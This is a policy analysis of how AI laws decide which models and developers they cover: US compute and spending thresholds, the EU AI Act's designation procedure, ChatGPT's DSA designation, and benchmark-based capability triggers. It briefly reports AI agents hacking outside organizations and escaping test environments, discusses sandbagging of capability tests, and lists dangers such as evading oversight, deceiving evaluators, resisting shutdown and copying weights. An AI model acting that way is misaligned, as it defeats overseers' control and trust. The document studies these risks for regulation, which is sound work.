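The fullest argument for a spending test predates the bill by a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, described earlier, also used $1 billion, but counted spending in a single year, so its threshold was about three times as high as the bill's. The sample text had no compute threshold or revenue requirement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with OpenAI's release of o1, when many people were expecting a much larger successor to GPT-4. A far smaller version, o1-mini, came out alongside it and beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. People disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

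They also argue that counting operations is getting harder. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, so legislators have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If models one day keep learning while people use them, a law that counts all that computation will cover nearly everything, but excluding it will miss part of the training. In another case, a covered model discovers a much better design, which the developer uses to train a second model below the threshold. A legislature could decide whether the second model should count, but states might reach different answers.

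Some dangers do not belong to any single model, so another part of the argument would hold even if compute were easy to count. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method that a company failed to protect. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A developer might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Rules that apply to one model at a time would not cover the danger of combining the two.

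Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates medicines one by one, because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial firms as whole institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A widely used AI system seems more like a financial product than a drug, because it needs continual monitoring and protection against new attacks.

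They also expect a company test to need fewer updates, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. The list of companies is also easier for legislators without technical training to follow. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, few enough for a small regulator to know well.

### Objections and replies

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, makes the opposing case on much the same grounds as Heim and Koessler. It argues that compute is easy to measure, that a compute threshold spares small developers, and that compute is strongly correlated with capability for a given type of model.

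The qualification "for a given type of model" is important because o1 was a new type, and a stall would encourage developers to look for others. Ball and Ramakrishnan also have a good answer on small developers, since a high spending threshold exempts them just as well. They are less convincing on measurement. Their definition covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at about the level of typical human thinking, which is as open to dispute as the treatment of restarted training runs.

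Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how the growth of pretraining helped regulators. They could see who was building large models by tracking scarce chips and energy, and could roughly predict a model's capability from the resources that went into it. A spending test keeps some of that visibility, because billions of dollars are hard to hide, but it cannot replace the predictions, because nobody has found a law that predicts a model's capability from its developer's budget.

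The objection about efficient newcomers is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to rely less on model-based rules without abolishing them, so a legislature could keep a separate rule for dangerous models from small companies. But they point out that no one has found a better measure of a model than compute, and an efficient developer uses little compute. To cover such a company, their proposal needs a capability test, which they consider premature.

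A spending trigger could combine several tests, requiring a company to meet either all of them or any one. The FRONTIER Act requires all of them. If it had instead covered any company that had either trained a model above 10^26 operations or spent $1 billion on general-purpose AI, it would have reached a developer that spent $5 billion but had no model above 9 × 10^25 operations. It would also have reached laboratories without sales. A few more large companies with harmless projects would have been covered too, but a quick exemption would probably be enough for them.

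### The proposals of late 2026

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill sets a federal floor and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. A floor lets states pass stricter rules, which removes the July bill's most serious side effect.

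Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

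None of these accounts gives a compute, revenue or spending threshold for any of the three proposals, and neither does the SAFE Act's first outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes that outline as a set of requirements for "frontier labs". This comparison therefore omits the proposals' scope rules, including whether Trahan's revision keeps the July spending test.

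The heavier duties make the missing figures more important. A company can publish a safety framework fairly cheaply, but a release permit or resident evaluators could delay its products for months. SAFE would also let federal officials require developers to set limits on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute and research spending are both such inputs, so an official who wanted to limit them would need a good way to measure them, even if the law did not use them to decide which companies it covered.

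Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, has drawn attention mostly for other reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after the criticism.

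The only scope figure in public accounts of the draft is a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, objected to it the day after the leak. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

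If compute is the draft's only test, Sacks is partly right. At the rental price used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford, and Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above that level by mid-2025. But "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration, because most technology companies use other companies' models and have no reason to train their own at that scale. The published accounts do not make clear whether the draft also has a revenue or spending test that would exempt start-ups.

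A good reason to want the lower figure, though, is that it would still cover some models that better post-training had brought below 10^26 operations. A spending test could meet Sacks's objection by keeping the heavier duties for companies with large development budgets. This would combine the lower compute figure reported from Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion test, but it would still leave out an efficient developer like Magic, whose training run used only about 10^24 operations.

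The Center for Data Innovation would have federal officials write a definition based on capability and update it as the technology changes, which would avoid the choice between 10^25 and 10^26.

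## How the European Commission can designate a model by capability or user reach

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk because of its capability, even if training it took fewer than 10^25 operations. Each designation applies to a single model and brings it under stricter rules. California's officials have no similar power.

### The two conditions in Article 51

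*Article 51* puts a model in the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also put a model in this class by deciding that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those capabilities.

The act presumes that a model meets the first condition once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, so in most cases nobody has to measure its capability. California's figure of 10^26 is instead part of the definition of a frontier model. A provider, meaning the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, can argue against the EU presumption, and a model can have high-impact capabilities without reaching the EU figure. The Commission can change that figure, add benchmarks to it and amend the criteria for designation through delegated acts, which are rules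 it adopts under powers in the act.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these articles. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under its interpretation, the standard for "most advanced" rises as the best models improve.

Both conditions apply only to general-purpose models. Under the guidelines' rough test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video, though some models that meet the test don't qualify and some that fail it do. Magic's efficient run of about 10^24 operations is well above that threshold. If Magic offered such a model in the EU, the Commission could at least consider designating it.

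This scheme has a gap for very efficient models. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations to train a model as good as the best on the market. Under the first condition, the model belongs in the stricter class from the start, without any decision by the Commission. But under the guidelines, only compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify, at least until the Commission adds other indicators. The developer would have the safety duties of the class without having to tell anyone, and it could easily persuade itself that its model was not quite good enough to count. A designation by the Commission would settle whether the model belongs in the class.

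### Notification and the chance to rebut

The European Commission's *Article 52* (official text as amended up to July 2026) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the first condition or of learning that the model will meet it.

The guidelines expect providers to estimate their total training compute before pretraining starts. A company planning to use 2.3 × 10^25 operations should therefore notify the Commission before it has a model. If a company plans to use only 8 × 10^24, it doesn't have to notify, but it must keep track of any compute it adds. Adding 3 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, for example, would bring its total to 1.1 × 10^25. The two-week notification period would start when the company knows that it will cross the threshold. The later training counts because the Commission treats everything the provider does after the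 start of a large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The provider can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Its most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. Under the guidelines, the provider should support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training has not finished. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so an exception is probably easier to justify for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations than for one trained with 10^26. It does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

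The provider's duties still apply while the Commission considers these arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a company with a mediocre model could spend months complying with rules meant for the most capable models.

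The procedure resembles the quick exemptions that Brundage and colleagues suggested for reducing false positives. It will matter more as computing gets cheaper, because many of the models above 10^25 operations will then be far behind the best. However, the act provides for these arguments only at notification. There seems to be no procedure for removing a model from the class if it was among the best when it crossed the threshold but has since been overtaken, because the act offers later reassessment only for models the Commission has designated.

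### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on general-purpose AI. According to *Recital 113*, an explanatory passage of the act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these alerts should tell the AI Office about models that may belong in the stricter class. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, since under Article 52 it only "may" designate a model.

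There are two kinds of designation, and the duties start at different times:

| How a model enters the stricter class | When the provider's duties begin |
|---|---|
| It passes 10^25 operations and the provider notifies the Commission | When the model passes the threshold |
| It meets the first condition, the provider fails to notify, and the Commission designates it | When the model met the condition, even if the Commission finds out much later |
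| The Commission designates it under the criteria in Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider |

A provider that fails to notify has broken the law, and the Commission can fine it. A designation under Annex XIII, a list of criteria at the end of the act, does not imply wrongdoing, and the duties are not backdated. This is fair to the provider, but the duties may take effect late. If the Commission designates a downloadable model three months after release, the provider must start assessing and reducing the model's risks, but it cannot retrieve the copies people have already made.

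The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. If the Commission designated a model on March 1, 2027, the provider could apply from September 1. If the Commission confirmed the designation on December 1, the provider could not apply again until June 1, 2028. A good reason might be that competitors had released much better models, because the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. This reason would be harder to find if progress had plateaued.

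Designation makes the biggest difference to developers of open models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free and open-source models need not draw up technical documentation for the authorities or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. If a model is classed as posing systemic risk, its provider loses these exemptions and takes on the additional duties for that class.

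A designation also covers only the model that the Commission examined. The guidelines treat improved versions of that model as the same model, but a new pretraining run produces a new one. If that run uses less than 10^25 operations, the Commission would have to start the designation process again. If the Commission needs six months to reach a decision, a developer that trains a new, efficient model every six months could replace each model by the time it is designated.

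### The criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission has to take seven criteria into account when it decides whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. They appear in Springflod's *Annex XIII* (2024), a consultancy's copy of the official text, and they fall into three groups:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The number of parameters; the quality or size of the data set; training compute, which the Commission can also gauge from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training |
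| Capability | The types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences; results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the range of tasks the model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use |
| Reach | Whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach; the number of registered end users |

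All seven criteria concern the model. The annex does not include the developer's revenue, research budget or staff, and it includes training cost only as a way of estimating compute.

Compute, parameter count and data set size are a poor guide to the models the Commission most needs the power to designate. A model below 10^25 operations has used little compute by the standards of the act, and a distilled one may also have few parameters and a small data set. If the Commission gave all seven criteria equal weight, such a model would look harmless on three of them, however capable it was. Data quality is a better guide, because Patel and Han found that better data had done more to make pretraining efficient than better model designs and training methods. An unusually good data set could therefore count in favor of designating a small model.

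DeepSeek's V3 shows how the inputs can conflict. It has 671 billion parameters, more than Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token and took less than a tenth as much compute to train as Llama did. The annex does not specify whether the Commission should count all the parameters or only those in use, so V3 could be treated as either larger or smaller than Llama.

The act does not require the Commission to weigh the criteria equally. The Commission's FAQ on AI agents says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. The capability criteria can also capture gains from inference, which a count of training operations misses, because an evaluator can let the model reason for as long as a real user might. However, benchmarks may not be reliable enough to support a contested legal decision.

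### Whether reach alone would be enough

The annex has two criteria on reach, the number of registered business users and the number of registered end users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU, or about one in every 3,000 of the EU's more than 30 million businesses. The criterion on end users has no threshold. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, also uses a figure of 10,000 business users, but combines it with 45 million monthly end users and a high threshold for the company's turnover or market value.

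A model that meets the presumption satisfies only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission would still have to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in the first condition. A modest customer-service model with 12,000 business customers therefore does not enter the stricter class automatically.

One argument that reach could be enough is that Article 51 refers to capabilities "or" an impact. Recital 111, one of the act's explanatory passages, states more explicitly that a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The guidelines give this reading some further support. They allow the Commission to accept that a model does not belong in the class, perhaps because it lacks high-impact capabilities, and later to designate the same model under Annex XIII. The Commission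 might do this because the model had improved or because many more people had started using it.

However, the act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The definition mentions reach only as one way such a risk can affect the EU market. The guidelines rely on the same wording to let a provider avoid the classification by showing that its model lacks those capabilities. Recital 111 itself attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities" and says the Commission should make an overall assessment of the criteria. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

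The word "equivalent" is also hard to apply, because the first condition mentions capabilities but no impact to compare a model's impact with. The General FAQ compares both with those of the most advanced models. On that reading, 10,000 business users would be far too few to show equivalent impact, since the leading models almost certainly have many times more.

The Commission could probably designate a model mainly on its reach if the model was somewhat behind the best but had tens of millions of users. If the Commission relied only on the model having 10,000 business users, the provider would have a good case for challenging the designation in court. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can rule authoritatively on how far the Commission can rely on reach.

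### User numbers as a measure

User numbers show how far a failure would spread. If a model with 50 million users begins to give dangerous medical advice, it can hurt far more people than a model with 5,000 users and the same fault. The count also does not depend on whether the model's abilities came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation, or on how long it reasons before answering, so this test would still work if pretraining stalled.

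User reach is a much weaker measure of the risk from deliberate misuse. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could do great damage with 200 users if one is a criminal, while a translation model with 100 million users may pose little risk of this kind.

User numbers also come late, as Bommasani and colleagues noted about all tests of impact. Under Recital 111, thresholds could take into account the number of users a model "may affect", which would allow forecasts and reduce the problem a little. An established company that puts a new model into an app with 100 million users knows the approximate reach before release, but a start-up releasing its first model does not.

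Users are hardest to count when a model can be downloaded. The annex refers to registered users, but people can often download a model without registering, copy the files and run them on a private computer. An open model could therefore be among the most widely used in Europe and have hardly any registered users. Download figures are not much help, because one download by a cloud company might lead to thousands of business users, and automated software might download the same files every day for a single team.

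Users can be difficult to count even when the developer hosts the model. A company might hold 20 accounts, and a person who uses a chatbot without logging in is not a registered user. The business presumption depends on how many business users the provider has "made available" the model to, regardless of how many use it. If the Commission read those words literally, a model might pass 10,000 on the day a cloud service added it to a catalog from which every business customer in the EU could select it.

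The largest gap is models that companies use only internally, which have no outside users. The rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, for example through an online interface or a download. According to the General FAQ, this includes using a model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used its own model to decide on loans would presumably be covered. An AI laboratory that used its best model only for research might not be, since the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

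The Commission already faces a version of this question. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, and that it was unclear whether the act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Commission could not have anticipated these incidents by counting users. One argument for jurisdiction is that the guidelines treat a model's life, and its provider's duty to manage systemic risks, as beginning at the start of pretraining. But that argument is easier to make for a model that eventually reaches the market than for one that never does.

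### ChatGPT and the test of 45 million users

The EU has more experience with user numbers under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms and search engines. A service meets the threshold for the DSA's strictest rules if it reaches at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The extra duties had not yet begun as of early December, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

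OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 31, 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. That is three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI described the figure as approximate and calculated it only to comply with the DSA.

Even so, the decision was slow, coming ten months after OpenAI declared 120 million users in October 2025. In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that she hoped to finish in the first quarter of the year, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026). The Commission missed that target by five months. The duties will apply about 15 months after OpenAI's declaration, long enough for a leading developer to release several generations of models.

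The difficulty was deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is; the number of users can hardly have caused the delay. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a paper by two researchers at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, describes ChatGPT as a hybrid because it searches the web when a user asks, like a search engine, but also has custom applications and lasting conversations, which resemble a platform. The label has consequences beyond the DSA's strictest rules. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label would have brought a "safe harbour", a protection from liability.

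Commentators disagree about the decision's scope. Stan reads it as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find that the decision does not appear to separate the two. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat because of its social network, not its messaging, but did not split up the service. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search, but they regard its status as unsettled. Their more cautious reading seems better because the Commission's supervision has barely started.

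Vermeulen and Lemoine stress that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience, because many conversations never involve a web search. A model that answered without searching the web could reach just as many people and not add to this figure.

The DSA designation does not put any OpenAI model in the AI Act's stricter class. The DSA regulates a service regardless of which model it uses, and its duties cover areas such as illegal content, elections, minors and mental well-being. It does not require OpenAI to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The DSA's user threshold is also more decisive than the one in Annex XIII, because the Commission does not have to show that a search engine or platform with 45 million users is dangerous or advanced before designating it.

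A DSA designation affects who supervises AI. Under amendments the EU agreed in 2026, the AI Office has exclusive authority, within limits, over AI systems that are part of designated platforms or search engines, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It has the same authority over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, so ChatGPT would probably have come under the AI Office even without a DSA designation.

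### Designations and enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced the designation of any model trained with less than 10^25 operations under the AI Act, though it may have designated one without announcing it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no such list seems to be public yet. Reports of a designation that appear only on websites other than the Commission's should count as unconfirmed, especially since readers can easily mistake ChatGPT's designation under the DSA for one under the AI Act.

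The Commission might not have used the power because the compute threshold already covers most of the leading models, and because the rules for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek's V3, probably the best-known strong model trained with less than 10^25 operations, came out in December 2024, so it falls under the later deadline.

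The scientific panel is also new. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, so nobody could send a qualified alert for the first ten months. The Commission's November 25 notice, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, describes early discussions on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. It mentions the AI Office's first enforcement actions but no alert or designation.

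The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can request information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers if the dialogues are not enough. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

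*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, adds practical details. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at any level available to the provider's own employees. It can require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot see which tests the evaluators run. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with the provider in the past 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act.

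These powers could help with designation, because the regulation refers to evaluations of general-purpose models, not just those in the stricter class. If the Commission suspected that an efficient model was as capable as the best models, it might be able to test it before deciding whether to designate it. The Commission would still need a legal ground for the evaluation, such as checking whether the provider was complying with its existing duties, and a provider that had never had to notify anyone might well dispute it.

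So far the Commission has used its new powers on companies that everyone already regarded as frontier developers. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their loss-of-control incidents, with questions from the panel. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since.

The Commission could miss an efficient model from an unfamiliar developer. The developer may not have notified the Commission, the model's training compute would not prompt a review, and it may have few registered users. To designate the model, staff would have to notice it, test it and write a decision that could survive a court challenge. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. They could perhaps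 handle a few designations a year on top of their other work. If a pretraining stall led to dozens of capable models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the Commission would have to choose which ones to examine, or find a capability test that it could apply to all of them.

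## Measuring capability well enough for a legal trigger

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the year's new Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. If these figures include post-training, these models fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, although Anthropic is one of the companies the law's supporters had in mind.

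A capability test would cover such models however developers trained them, but it is harder to write into law. A legislature writing a compute test has to pick a number and decide which operations count. For a capability test, someone has to choose which ability matters, how to measure it and where to set the threshold, then defend those choices if a company challenges them in court. Article 51 of the EU AI Act leaves most of these choices open, calling only for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

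### General ability and specific dangers

Some measures describe a model's general capability. Epoch AI tracks progress with several, including its Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of difficult mathematics tests. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is also a general measure.

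Nobody knows whether ten points at the top of a capability index represent the same gain in ability as ten points at the bottom. This makes it hard to measure the pace of progress, but for a legal trigger the index only has to rank models correctly. An index could also help a regulator keep a compute threshold up to date. Epoch AI combines capability scores with compute data to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the compute developers need for the same result, and officials could lower the threshold at that rate without testing every model.

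General ability is only a proxy for danger, so a model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else could get a low general score. Tests for a specific danger avoid this problem, but they cost more. To measure how much a model helps with biological weapons, for example, evaluators might give one group of novices the model and another group only internet access, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Such a test takes volunteers, expert graders and probably weeks of work.

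Evaluators also have to keep parts of these tests secret, because the material may be dangerous and developers could train against it. This makes the results harder to contest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but a company can't easily find errors in questions it hasn't seen.

### Why the same model gets different scores

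A model's score depends on how the evaluator sets up the test. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) reports that most of the best results on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten possible answers per question, come from elaborate set-ups. The evaluator might show the model 32 worked examples and let it try each question eight times. Tools also matter for programming tasks, since a model that can run its code and edit files will fix mistakes it would otherwise leave in.

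The amount of inference compute can matter even more. When Hobbhahn and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, the model kept running out of tokens before it answered. It scored 7 percent on hard four-option science questions, where guessing should score about 25 percent. DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, scored 55 percent. Hobbhahn and colleagues noticed and reported the fault, but a regulator that accepted the score would have ranked one of the best open reasoning models of early 2025 near the bottom.

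A developer close to a legal threshold has a reason to want a low score. It could train its model to do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging, or run the test with poor tools and a small token allowance. Hobbhahn and colleagues would prohibit training on the test questions and specify the exact test procedure. If a regulator got a much higher score with the same procedure, the regulator's result would replace the developer's.

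They also expect developers to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. This seems optimistic, because a company could submit a mediocre score under the official procedure and truthfully advertise a much better one from its own set-up. A company that uses its best model only internally also has no need to impress customers with a high score. Stricter audits might catch deliberate underperformance, but Brundage and colleagues say the level of auditing needed to rule out significant deception isn't feasible yet.

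### A method for the EU's high-impact capabilities

Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote their proposal for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. The proposal covers only general ability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), from the same collection of studies, covers safety benchmarks.

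The method turns several benchmark results into one score. For their worked example, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro; GPQA-diamond, the set of hard science questions; the most difficult level of MATH, a set of competition problems; and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They put the four sets of results on a common scale, so that a test with widely scattered results would not dominate. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. This produced the following formula, in which each result is a fraction between 0 and 1:

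score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, 43.9 on GPQA-diamond, 47.6 on MATH and 90.2 on HumanEval. The formula gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25, or about 0.98 (0.99 with unrounded weights). Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o's score as the pass mark in their example, and nine of the 33 models reached it.

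For four of the models, it is possible to compare this result with the EU's compute test:

| Model | Capability score | Training compute | Above 10^25 operations | Reaches GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 1.11 | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

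The two tests give different results for every model except GPT-4o, which passes the capability test by definition. Four models are too few for a general conclusion, but the results show both kinds of error that critics of compute thresholds describe. The compute test leaves out two capable Chinese models and includes a weaker American one.

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking depended on their choices. When they added random errors of around 5 percentage points to every result, about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order, judging by the rank correlation they report. Leaving out any one benchmark had a similar effect. They consider this robust enough for practical purposes but call the analysis preliminary.

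A stable ranking still leaves cases near the pass mark uncertain, and those are the ones companies would take to court. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. Four more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it above the pass mark. The proposed procedure has the model answer with some randomness and averages three runs for most of the tests, which reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it. A regulator could add a margin of error, but it would then have to decide whether models within that margin count as above or below the pass mark.

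The data would also need more work before anyone relied on them. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a higher mathematics result than OpenAI's o1-preview, presumably because the Llama result is one of the few missing values that Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in statistically. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures. The combined score explains only 69 percent of the variation in the results, so two models with the same score can have quite different strengths.

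A plain average of the four test results might be easier to defend than the formula, because a judge could check it on a calculator. The formula gives the tests almost equal weight, and the average picks out the same nine models. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a similar version for a regulator that wants something the public can follow.

To save money, they would test models in stages. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, and one that passed would next take the science and mathematics tests. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests, which in the full proposal include tasks that a model carries out as an agent. They suggest avoiding benchmarks that cost more than about $1,000 or take one skilled person more than three days. The percentages are only illustrative, but such stages would exempt a specialized hacking model with poor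 general knowledge before anyone had tested it on code.

Any fixed set of tests also goes out of date. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and companies have since stopped reporting the score. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent. A pass mark of 80 percent would have looked very demanding in 2020, but by 2025 it would have given a regulator almost no information about the leading models.

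Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend revising the tests, the pass mark and the procedure every six months. If the Commission put these details into delegated acts, it would struggle to meet that schedule, because the European Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object to each one.

The choice of reference model matters far more than the weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o to represent the situation in February 2025, but wrote that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July. With o1-preview as the reference, only two of the 33 models would have passed instead of nine. They leave it to the authority that enforces the law to choose the reference model, and so how far down the ranking the duties apply, on legal, policy and risk grounds.

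### Leaving the definition to officials

American proposals would give these decisions to the Commerce Department. In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, put forward the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which contains no compute, cost or revenue figure. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would then designate the models and developers the law covers.

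The bill tells the Secretary to give particular weight to whether a model can do, or might well do, any of the things that developers would have to report. These include:

- evading human oversight, deceiving evaluators or resisting shutdown
- trying to copy its own weights out of the developer's control
- helping with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure at a dangerous scale
- speeding up or automating AI research without a prompt to do so
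- helping people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they could not otherwise have built

This is much clearer about which abilities matter than the EU's comparison with "the most advanced" models. But the bill does not specify how to test for any of them or what result is too high, and 180 days is very little time to work that out for five dangers. The words "or other" would let the Secretary fall back on a compute threshold, which seems the most likely initial outcome.

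A designated developer would have to report a dangerous capability or incident within seven days of learning about it, and could be fined up to $2 million for each day of a violation. But the reporting duty applies only to models the Secretary has already designated, so a small company that discovered its undesignated model could help make a pathogen would not have to tell anyone. The Secretary's power to demand records also seems to reach only developers and others already subject to the law. Officials would need some other way to find out about a capable model from an unfamiliar company, a problem the European Commission also has.

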